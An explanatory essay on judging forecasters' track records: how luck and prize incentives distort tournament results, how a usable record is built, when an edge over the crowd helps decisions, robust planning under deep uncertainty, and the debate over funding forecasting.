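With enough entrants, somebody is bound to be very lucky. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 entrants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The most skilled entrant always gave the exact probability, the least skilled missed by about 30 percentage points, and the rest were spread evenly between them. Each miss was equally likely to be too high or too low.

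The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate entrant. The most accurate entrants never won, even though the best of them would probably beat any given rival one-on-one.

In the simplest case, every event has a 50% chance, and a perfect forecaster scores exactly 0.25 on every question, whatever happens. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random averages 0.26, but over 100 questions luck typically moves that average by 0.01 in either direction, so he has about a 16% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. If 100 people forecast like this, the luckiest will typically score about 0.235. The very best forecasters can't be lucky in the same way, because they all make nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score.

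The paradox depends on some entrants being almost perfect. When Aldous had the best entrant be off by 15 points and the worst by 45, the more accurate entrants won more often than the less accurate, though still less often than one might expect. He also assumed that entrants' errors are unrelated, which he considers a serious weakness of the model. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so luck affects many of them together and changes their ranking less.

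Results suggest a mixture of skill and luck. Most of the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters kept their status the next year, though by then they also had better teammates. In the Metaculus Cup, two of the top ten people from the spring were in the top ten again partway through the summer, by Alexander's count. If several hundred people entered, luck alone would rarely put two of them back in the top ten, but the other eight were not there.

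### When only first place pays

A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she believes, but she may have a better chance of finishing first if she exaggerates. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two people competing to forecast a single event. One believes it has an 80% chance and the other 90%. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so by her own estimate she has a 20% chance of winning. If she says 95% instead, she wins if it happens, which raises her chance to 80%.

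In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a contest to forecast the American college basketball championship on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. He explained that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then looked for the entry with the highest chance of finishing in the top five. His win is good evidence of skill at winning contests, but weaker evidence that his stated probabilities were the most accurate.

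*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that exaggeration can still help a forecaster win when there are many questions, contrary to what many people have assumed, and that a clear leader is tempted to understate his confidence instead. In the paper's example, the leader knows which of two outcomes has a 90% chance on every question, while everyone else says 50% and scores 0.25 whatever happens. If the leader honestly says 90%, he stays ahead as long as the unlikely outcome occurs on fewer than 30% of the questions. Saying 70% raises that limit to 40%.

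The extra safety is worth very little, because with 32 questions the chance of that many surprises is already below one in a thousand. It also worsens his expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13, so anyone reading the record later will underestimate him. MacKay did something similar in 2010 when he was leading with a few matches left. He switched to more cautious probabilities, then found that they were almost the same as the runner-up's. Monroe and colleagues find that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they could win and neither knows much about the other's forecasts.

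The simplest remedy is to pay everyone in proportion to their score. Organisers who prefer a single prize can use a lottery. Witkowski and colleagues prove that a rule for awarding one prize can always make honesty the best policy only if it picks the winner partly by chance. In their lottery for two people, each starts with a 50% chance of the prize, and the one with the better Brier score gains half the difference between their scores. In their example, the forecaster who honestly says 80% has a 48.5% chance of the prize if the event happens and 58.5% if it doesn't. Since she believes the event is 80% likely, she expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and 49.4% if she says 95%.

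Forecasters have the best chance of winning if they report what they believe, but the prize still goes almost at random. One proposal for reducing the role of chance is to hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most. With enough independent questions, the best forecaster almost surely wins.

Frongillo and colleagues study a different lottery that also works when questions are correlated. Their proof guarantees a 95% chance of picking, from 100 entrants, someone whose expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best, but only if the contest has about 390,000 independent questions. If the questions come in blocks of five, the guarantee requires 25 times as many. The proof covers the worst case, so real contests could probably manage with fewer. Few organisers use any of these lotteries, and most contests still give the prize to whoever has the best score.

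### What people leave out of their records

Outside tournaments, forecasters usually choose their own questions. If they are compared with the crowd, they gain little by picking easy questions, but they can still gain by answering only where they know more than others. That is a sensible way to bet, but you then can't tell from their record how well they would forecast the subjects they avoided. A tournament can correct for this by giving anyone who skips a question the crowd's forecast, so that skipping it adds nothing to their lead.

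Leaving failures out of a track record does more damage. Somebody who guesses at random on 100 questions with even odds has about a 3% chance of getting at least 60 right. If he guesses under ten different names and shows us only the best record, the chance that it has at least 60 right is 25%. The same selection happens without anyone cheating when many people make forecasts and newspapers interview those who turned out to be right.

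A famous success proves little. Suppose 1,000 commentators each predict a different surprising event, and each event has a 5% chance. About 50 of them will be right, and each of those 50 can point to a prediction that hardly anyone else made. To judge one of them, we need to know what else he predicted and how likely he said each event was. A single correct prediction of a 5% event is more useful evidence if he wrote down 30% beforehand than if he wrote "this could well happen", because we can compare the 30% with his other forecasts.

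Vague wording lets a forecaster decide what he meant after he knows the outcome, which is how one list of Kurzweil's predictions could score both 86% and 7%. Precise wording helps only if somebody can still check the answer. Open Philanthropy points out that an agency may stop reliably measuring a quantity before the forecast comes due, especially if that is decades away. A forecaster can guard against this by naming a second source and saying what happens to the question if both disappear.

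### How far a good record should move our trust

Imagine that a market gives 100 independent events a 50% chance each. On every one, a forecaster picks a side and gives it 60%. If she has an edge of 10 points, she will be right 60% of the time, and if she has none, 50%. She gets 60 right. That result is

1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ = 7.5

times as likely if she has the edge as if she doesn't. The same number is what she would have multiplied her money by if she had bet on every forecast by Kelly's rule at fair odds.

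How much we should trust her also depends on how common such an edge is. If one forecaster in ten has it, the odds that she has it were 1 to 9 before we saw her record. Multiplying by 7.5 makes them 7.5 to 9, or a 45% chance. The table gives the result for other records with the same success rate.

| Record | If 10% of forecasters have the edge | If 1% have it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 right out of 20 | 14% | 1.5% |
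| 30 out of 50 | 23% | 3% |
| 60 out of 100 | 45% | 7% |
| 240 out of 400 | 99.7% | 97% |

The starting figure for the chance that a forecaster has an edge should come from people who forecast against the same crowd. About 3% of Polymarket accounts made profits persistently, according to the study Gomez-Cram describes. If 3% of traders also have a 10-point edge, which is probably too high, getting 60 out of 100 forecasts right would raise the chance that a trader has that edge to only 19%. For someone forecasting against common opinion instead of a market, the starting figure could be far higher, and a much shorter record might be persuasive.

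Forecasters differ in how much better they really are than the crowd, so we should also ask how much of an observed lead will last. Suppose forecasters are typically about 0.005 better or worse than the crowd, and luck over fifty questions typically adds or subtracts 0.014. Then, on average, only about a ninth of an observed lead is real. Someone who finished a season 0.03 ahead should expect to be about 0.003 ahead in the next one. After 400 questions, about half of an observed lead would be real.

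### Shortcuts

Waiting for hundreds of questions to settle is slow, so researchers have looked for quicker signs of skill. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a paper with the same title as the Telling the Future article, presents a one-hour test and reports that the test explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy. That would make it very useful for screening volunteers. But much of the variation among volunteers may come from people who forecast badly, and a test that identifies them won't necessarily identify people who can beat a market price.

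Another shortcut is to score people before anyone knows the outcomes. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, write that past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than any other factor. A *proxy score* replaces the missing outcome with something already available, usually the crowd's forecast. If the crowd says 65%, someone who says 60% immediately gets a good score, and someone who says 20% gets a bad one.

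Proxy scores, which measure how close a forecaster is to the crowd, work for picking good forecasters because the crowd is usually closer to the truth than most of its members. But they can't identify who is better than the crowd. A forecaster who copies the crowd exactly gets a perfect score, and one who rightly disagrees with it scores worse the more she disagrees.

### From months to decades

Most good track records consist of questions that settle within a year, and people often want to use them to decide whom to believe about the next thirty years. Some of the skill should carry over, since a forecaster can start from base rates and avoid overconfidence however far ahead the question is. But superforecasters also become more accurate by updating often and learning how their earlier forecasts turned out, and neither helps much with a single forecast for 2050.

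In the 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their views of long-term risks. The most accurate people included both optimists and pessimists about 2100, so we can't use short-term accuracy to choose between the two groups. We also can't check yet whether the more accurate people made better long-term forecasts, because nobody knows the outcomes.

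Even that conclusion is tentative. Only 38 questions had settled, and many of them were related, so luck probably had a large effect on who counted as accurate. If luck caused 80% of the variation in short-term scores, a true correlation of 0.5 between skill and beliefs would typically show up as only 0.22. When more of the questions settle in 2030, the institute can check whether forecasters who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight.

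The 25-year forecasts of borders and nuclear weapons give some indirect evidence that skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. Experts had a short-term edge on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and Tetlock and colleagues found that accuracy fell faster on borders as the forecasts looked further ahead. So an edge on short-term questions may be a sign that a subject is predictable further ahead. But this compares two subjects and doesn't follow individuals from short questions to long ones. The researchers say the study's weaknesses also include small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a flawed probability scale and too little time to think. In 1997 they also collected forecasts of nuclear war over 50 and 100 years, the last of which will be settled in 2097.

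Skill at forecasting unprecedented events is even harder to prove, because a record of ordinary questions contains nothing like them. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 2% a year, and a forecaster says 2% while the crowd says 1%. By the formula for sample size, telling her edge from luck would take about 3,100 independent questions of this kind, or about 3,100 years at one question a year. Combining many different rare events would be faster, but it would measure her skill at forecasting rare events in general, and this disaster might be unlike the others.

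People have to judge whether a record applies, and they may be tempted to decide that it doesn't when they dislike the answer. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. His own movement was putting money and effort into such a treaty, and he concluded that the question was probably outside what these systems are good at. He may be right, since they have little or no record on anything similar, and he admits that dismissing their answers looks bad. His objection would carry more weight if he had written it down before he saw the numbers, because he would then have had to discount an answer of 40% too.

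### What a usable record contains

A record is usable if a stranger can work out the forecaster's lead over the crowd without asking her anything. Each entry needs the exact question, the rule and source for settling it, the date and probability of her forecast, and the crowd's probability on the same date. The crowd's probability has to come from a named source, such as the midpoint of a particular market's prices. For example, an entry might show that on 3 March she gave a 35% chance of a rise in interest rates by 30 June, when the probability on a particular exchange was 28%. If rates did not rise, her Brier score was 0.12 and the exchange's was 0.08, so hers was worse by 0.04.

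A forecaster's track record should include every question she agreed to answer, preferably questions that someone else chose, and show her original forecasts alongside any revisions. It also helps to know whether she was competing for a prize. Separate results for each subject and time horizon are useful too, because an overall score could hide that she did much better than the crowd on next month's football but worse on next year's technology.

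The total should come with a margin for luck that accounts for related questions. Suppose she has answered 120 questions, but they overlap so much that they provide only as much information as 40 independent ones. If her forecasts typically differ from the crowd's by 10 percentage points, luck will typically move her average lead by up to 0.016. A lead of 0.012 is then too weak as evidence to bet on, though it isn't evidence against her either. With the same lead, she would need about 280 independent questions, seven times what she has now, to show that it was probably more than luck.

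## What to do when forecasts are poor, and when an edge does not help

A forecaster with a proven edge over the crowd can still make bad decisions. An edge helps in contests, such as betting and trading, where her gain depends on being more accurate than other people. The results of many other choices depend only on what happens in the world. For example, a flood will do the same damage to her house however her forecast compared with other people's.

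### A better forecast and the same loss

Suppose she can pay 20 for a flood barrier that would prevent a loss of 100, so the barrier is worth buying if the chance of a flood is above 20%. The true chance is 60%, but the crowd, here a betting market, puts it at 1%, and she puts it at 10%.

Under Kelly's rule, she would stake about 9% of her wealth in the market, and a flood would leave her with ten times what she started with. Over many such bets, her wealth would typically almost quadruple each time. But her 10% forecast is below the 20% threshold for buying the barrier, so she doesn't buy it, and neither do people who believe the market. She loses 60 on average, when she could have prevented the loss by spending 20.

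If the market forecast had been 60% and she had copied it, she would have had no edge, but she would have bought the barrier and been 40 better off on average. Only absolute accuracy matters for this choice, and her forecast only has to fall on the right side of 20%, so a forecast of 25% would have led her to the same decision as a perfect one.

Someone with a lower threshold, who can buy the same protection for 5, should act on the forecaster's 10% but not on the market's 1%. If people's thresholds were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, nine in a hundred would decide differently after switching from the market's forecast to hers. Averaged over all hundred, the switch would save 4.9% of the loss at stake, half the amount by which her expected Brier score beats the market's. An edge is therefore worth something to decision makers as a group, but it may be worth nothing for one person's decision.

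She could also try to use the market as insurance. At a price of 1%, she would spend 1 on contracts that pay 100 if the flood comes, far less than the barrier costs. This works if someone will accept a bet that large and can still pay after the flood, and if money can make up for what she loses.

Many choices are partly contests, in which a forecaster gains from the crowd's mistakes, but when a danger is shared those mistakes may hurt her too. When Crawford took precautions against covid in February 2020, anything he bought before the shops ran out was a gain from acting before other people. But his risk of infection would have been lower if his neighbours had acted as early as he did. Similarly, if a flood barrier has to protect the whole town and the town votes on it, someone who correctly puts the chance of a flood at 60% will get no barrier when everybody else puts it at 1%.

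### Knowledge that only moves wealth around

She could still sell her house and leave. If the buyer believes the market, she will get a good price and escape the loss, but the buyer will suffer it instead, and the flood will do just as much damage.

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed that this can happen with foreknowledge in general. In its example, everyone in a community has 100 units of corn now. Next year each person will have 200 units if the harvest is good, a 60% chance, or 80 if it is bad, a 40% chance. People can trade claims on next year's corn. A claim to one unit in a good year costs 0.3 units of present corn. A claim to one unit in a bad year costs 0.5 even though a bad year is less likely, because corn would be scarcer then.

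Suppose one man secretly learns the harvest will be good. He knows his claim to 80 units of corn in a bad year is worthless, so he sells it for 40 units of corn now. He uses these to buy claims to another 133 units in a good year, so he will have 333 units instead of 200. The extra corn comes entirely from the people he traded with.

If everyone learns the same thing before trading, nobody will pay anything for corn in a bad year. No bargains are left, and each person ends up with the 200 units they would have had anyway. The community would have no reason to pay for this information, even though one person would have paid a lot to be the only one who had it.

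Public foreknowledge becomes useful once people can change what they produce. In a second version, each person can give up one unit now to get 2.5 more next year, but must choose in advance whether to prepare for a good year or a bad one. Without information, they all prepare for a bad year, when corn is worth more. If everyone learns that the year will be good, they switch, and each gains 2.5 units that would otherwise have been wasted. If only one man knows, he gains 137.5 units, but the harvest doesn't improve. He still prepares for a bad year because he can sell his claims to bad-year corn at the old prices.

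Secrets tend to get out, though. Hirshleifer pointed out that once the man has bought his claims, he profits from telling everyone what he knows, because the claims will then rise in price. In a real market, a large purchase would also push up the price, and other people could learn something from the rise. This is how a prediction market can turn one trader's edge into a better public forecast. Traders' profits and losses add up to zero before fees, so most of the benefit to society has to come from people who use the price to make decisions.

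Those benefits may still be smaller than the cost of producing the forecast. Hirshleifer's example is a horse race that costs $100 to run and provides $5 worth of information about which horses to breed from. An owner who expects to win $90 by betting on his own horse won't pay for the race alone, but two such owners would pay for it together, even though they can't both be right. Disagreement can lead people to spend far more on settling a question than the answer is worth to anyone else.

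The model makes strong assumptions, including perfect markets and a trader too small to move prices, but it shows that a forecaster's profit is a poor measure of how useful her forecasts are to society. Profit can also understate their usefulness. If she convinces the town to build its barrier at a cost of 20 per household, each household will be 40 better off on average, though she may earn nothing.

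### Bets that cannot pay

Some bets are worthless even to the winner. A contract that pays $1 if humanity is extinct by 2040 is one example, because nobody would be alive to collect. People have a financial reason to sell such contracts but none to buy them, so the price should be close to zero however likely people think extinction is.

Two people can partly solve this problem if the sceptic pays first. Suppose Ann gives extinction by 2040 a 30% chance and Bob gives it 5%. Bob gives Ann $100 now, and she repays him with a bonus if they are both alive in 2040. Ignoring interest, Bob needs a repayment of more than about $105 to expect a gain, and Ann can accept up to about $143. At $120, both think they have a good deal. But if extinction happens, Ann will only have had the chance to spend the $100 beforehand, which won't have helped her survive. Bob also risks not being repaid if they both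 survive, because Ann may no longer have the money.

A similar problem arises if people survive but money loses most of its use. Suppose machines might make almost everything so cheap that an extra dollar would be worth a tenth of what it is today. Someone who gives this a 50% chance should pay at most 5 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens, and a seller who agrees on the odds should accept anything above 5 cents. An outsider could mistake the resulting price of about 5 cents for a 5% forecast, even though everyone in the market believes the chance is 50%.

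*Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, by the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, argues that prediction markets give people poor incentives to answer long-range and low-probability questions, and that paying experts and forecasters directly is often more useful. Direct payment gets the questions answered, but nobody can reward a forecaster for correctly predicting a catastrophe that kills everyone. We have to judge such forecasts by their reasoning and by the forecaster's record on other subjects.

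### Testing a plan against many futures

If a forecast could easily be off by 50 points, as the flood forecast was, it may be safer to ask how a plan would turn out in many different futures. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes methods for doing this. RAND uses *deep uncertainty* to mean that people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely each outcome is, or how much each one matters.

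The best-known of these methods is *robust decision making*. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the usual analysis backwards. It starts with a plan instead of a prediction and has four steps.

1. The people involved agree on their goals, the plans they are considering and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to work out how each plan would do in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different set of assumptions.
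3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the futures in which a plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. They compare the costs and benefits of changes that would prevent those failures. If no plan is good enough, they revise the plans and start again.

In 2007 RAND researchers used the method with a water agency in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and it ignored climate change. The researchers tested it in 200 futures up to 2030, with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water and the agency's success in carrying out the plan. They counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. It failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

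The plan's costs typically became high when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, at least 3% less of the rain reached the underground reserves, and climate change reduced imports by more than expected. Otherwise, the plan held up reasonably well. Knowing this was much more useful to the agency than a single rainfall forecast, because it showed which combination of changes to prepare for.

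The researchers then kept the plan's early steps but added a check every five years. If the gap between expected supply and demand had grown past a set limit, the agency would take further action. This alone cut the number of failures to about 30. The agency adopted the checks, along with more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which brought the number down to 25. The researchers found that doing everything on their list at once would have removed almost all the failures, but it would have been much harder to carry out.

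A fall from 120 failures to 30 means that the risk fell from 60% to 15% only if all 200 futures are equally likely, which nobody had established. There is also little evidence that the method leads to better results. Lempert and colleagues report that the agency's customers, including some who doubted climate change, came to support the plan. That is an achievement, but the researchers don't compare the agency's later costs with those of agencies that planned in the usual way.

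### Keeping an option open

A smaller example shows why the plan that suits the most likely future may not be the best choice. A town must decide how much electricity to generate for data centres that may or may not come. The table gives the total cost of each plan in each possible future, in millions of dollars. *Regret* is how much more a plan costs than the cheapest plan for that future.

| Plan | Demand stays flat (60%) | Demand doubles (30%) | Demand quadruples (10%) | Largest regret |
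|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small plant | 10 | 40 | 150 | 90 |
| Large plant | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Small plant with an option to expand | 20 | 35 | 75 | 15 |

A town that plans for the most likely future will build the small plant, which is the cheapest option if demand stays flat but costs 150 if demand quadruples. The town could instead build the small plant and pay an extra 10 now for land and permits, so that it can expand later if needed. This option never costs more than 15 above the best choice, whatever happens to demand. With the probabilities in the table, it also has the lowest average cost, at 30 compared with 33 for the small plant alone and 75 for the large one.

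The option is valuable only if the town uses it in time. The town therefore needs a *signpost*, something it can observe that warns of a particular future, and a rule for what to do when the signpost reaches a certain level. The water agency's five-year check was a signpost. Without a rule, people can keep debating whether the evidence is strong enough until it is too late to act.

Fast change makes signposts harder to use. Suppose demand doubles every year and the town needs two years to expand its plant. The town has to start when demand reaches a quarter of the existing plant's capacity. If it checks only once a year, demand may double between checks, so it has to start at an eighth. Checking every five years would be useless, because demand could grow 32-fold between checks.

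An early trigger also produces more false alarms. When demand is at an eighth of the limit, the town can hardly tell whether growth will continue or level off, for the same reason that the ceiling of a logistic curve is hard to estimate from early data. It can therefore respond in stages, taking a cheap step such as ordering designs at the first warning and delaying construction until the evidence is better. If even the cheap steps take longer than the change, the option is worthless and the town has to choose its plant now.

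### What probabilities still contribute

Planning for many futures still requires forecasts. Compared with the small plant, the option costs 10 more if demand stays flat, but saves 5 if demand doubles and 75 if it quadruples. If doubling has a 30% chance, the option has the lower average cost as long as the chance of quadrupling is above about 6.5%. The town only needs to know whether the chance is above that threshold, not whether it is 10% or 25%. A crude forecast may be enough, and people who disagree about the exact figure may still agree on the plan.

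Lempert and colleagues used probabilities in a similar way in a study of terrorism insurance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. In 2002 Congress created a federal guarantee for losses from very large attacks, and in 2007 it had to decide whether to renew the guarantee. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, assuming that a future Congress would give nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack.

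Many people found that unrealistic, so the RAND researchers tested every level of compensation from 0% to 100%. They varied 17 uncertain quantities over thousands of runs and found that the two that mattered most were how much Congress would compensate the uninsured and the chance of an attack that caused more than $40 billion in losses. They started with estimates of that chance from a company that advises insurers, then examined how wrong those estimates would have to be to reverse the answer. Renewal saved taxpayers money under a very wide range of assumptions, including almost any level of compensation above zero. Congress renewed the guarantee, though it might have done so without the study.

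Critics object that robust planning hides probabilities in the choice of futures, and the town's table shows how. Suppose someone adds a future in which demand grows tenfold, where the small plant costs 500, the large plant 120 and the option 350. The largest regret rises to 380 for the small plant and 230 for the option, but stays at 70 for the large plant. A town minimizing its largest regret would switch to the large plant, although nobody has said how likely tenfold growth is. With the relative probabilities of the other three futures unchanged, the large plant has a lower average cost than the option only if tenfold growth has at least a 16% chance. But leaving that future out amounts to giving it a chance of zero.

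Lempert and colleagues make a similar complaint about traditional planning with a handful of scenarios, whose selection "can appear arbitrary or biased". Instead of picking a few by hand, they have a computer search hundreds of futures for the ones that matter. This helps, but somebody still has to decide how much rainfall might decline in those futures. In *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a supporter of these methods accepts that the objection is justified but thinks research on choosing scenarios makes the problem manageable. The paper also warns against concentrating on extremely unrealistic worst cases, but calling a case unrealistic means judging it improbable.

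So the objection is right that nobody can avoid probabilities altogether. The most useful reply is that the method can show what people would have to believe to prefer one plan to another. Once the town knows that the large plant makes sense only if tenfold growth has at least a 16% chance, its residents can argue openly about whether the chance is that high, and ask forecasters with good records whether it is higher or lower.

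### Whether forecasting has changed decisions

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (Marcus Abramovitch, 2026) argues that very few decisions have turned out better because of forecasts. Abramovitch has no obvious reason to dislike forecasting, since he was the top-ranked forecaster on the website Manifold for about a year and has made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket. He wants donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, to stop funding forecasting. He estimates that they have given it nearly $100 million.

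He compares forecasting with other causes the movement supports, whose results include about 200,000 lives saved from malaria and hundreds of millions of hens no longer in cages. He thinks forecasting has no comparable results and has become a tool without a problem to solve, like the blockchain. He says people enjoy forecasting, so they convince themselves that moving a market from 57% to 53% improves the world.

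The threshold rule supports his point about small corrections. If the true chance is 53% and people's thresholds are spread evenly, moving their forecast from 57% to 53% saves them an average of 0.08% of the loss at stake, or $800 on a loss of $1 million. An edge that small makes little difference to a minister who faces a decision once, though a bettor who can repeat a small edge many times may get rich from it.

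Several people who work in forecasting agree with this part of his case. An employee of Founders Pledge, a charity that has funded forecasting projects, replied to Abramovitch that he knows of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 63% than on one of 65%. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* makes the same point from experience in government. Its author, a former adviser at the British Treasury, now runs the Swift Centre, which helps organisations use forecasts, and has met ministers who couldn't read a graph properly and senior officials who didn't know which risks they should be asking about.

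Both think the value lies in the work that produces the number. To make a forecast, people have to agree on a question, break it into parts and state their reasons. If two officials say a policy will "probably" work, they may not notice that one means 55% and the other 95%. The Swift Centre's director thinks finding such a gap is the most useful moment in the process. This benefit is plausible and doesn't require an edge over the crowd, but it is harder to test than accuracy, and the director's organisation sells this kind of help.

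The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute gives the fullest defence in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. He says the institute's work has influenced AI companies' safety policies and informed senior US national security officials, but that he can't make most of the details public. One reader answered that the companies would probably have behaved the same way without the forecasts. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the evidence and knowing what the companies would otherwise have done.

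His best public example involves the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted that AI systems would reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. The grantmaker told the institute that this contributed to its decision to fund the development of better benchmarks. The forecasts were too low, but as with the flood barrier, they only had to be on the right side of a threshold, and they were high enough to show that new tests were needed.

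He also admits that forecasting has had far less impact than he hoped, and says the institute would be more useful if it could identify whom to trust about AI progress. Coefficient Giving has closed its separate forecasting fund, which gave out $15.9 million in 2025, according to a reader of Abramovitch's essay. Another reader defends some of the spending on forecasts about lab-grown meat. Research into how hard the meat would be to produce may have led donors to put millions of dollars into campaigns against cages instead, though a third reader doubts that this was the right change.

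In the same discussion, a researcher who works with the Social Science Prediction Platform describes a more routine use of forecasts. Before running an experiment, she asks people to forecast how large its effect will be, and uses their answers to decide how many participants she needs. If they expect an effect half as large as she had assumed, she needs about four times as many participants. In her group's data, averaging several forecasts reduced the squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments removed about 60% of what was left. If the forecasts are too high, she may recruit too few participants, and the experiment will probably find nothing.

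None of this shows that the $100 million was well spent. Forecasting would have repaid that sum if it had improved the results of $10 billion of other spending by 1%, which is possible, but nobody has measured it. The same researcher is planning a trial that will assign forecasts at random and test how they affect decisions in practice. The trial would be better evidence than the examples on either side, especially if it also records whether recipients got better results.
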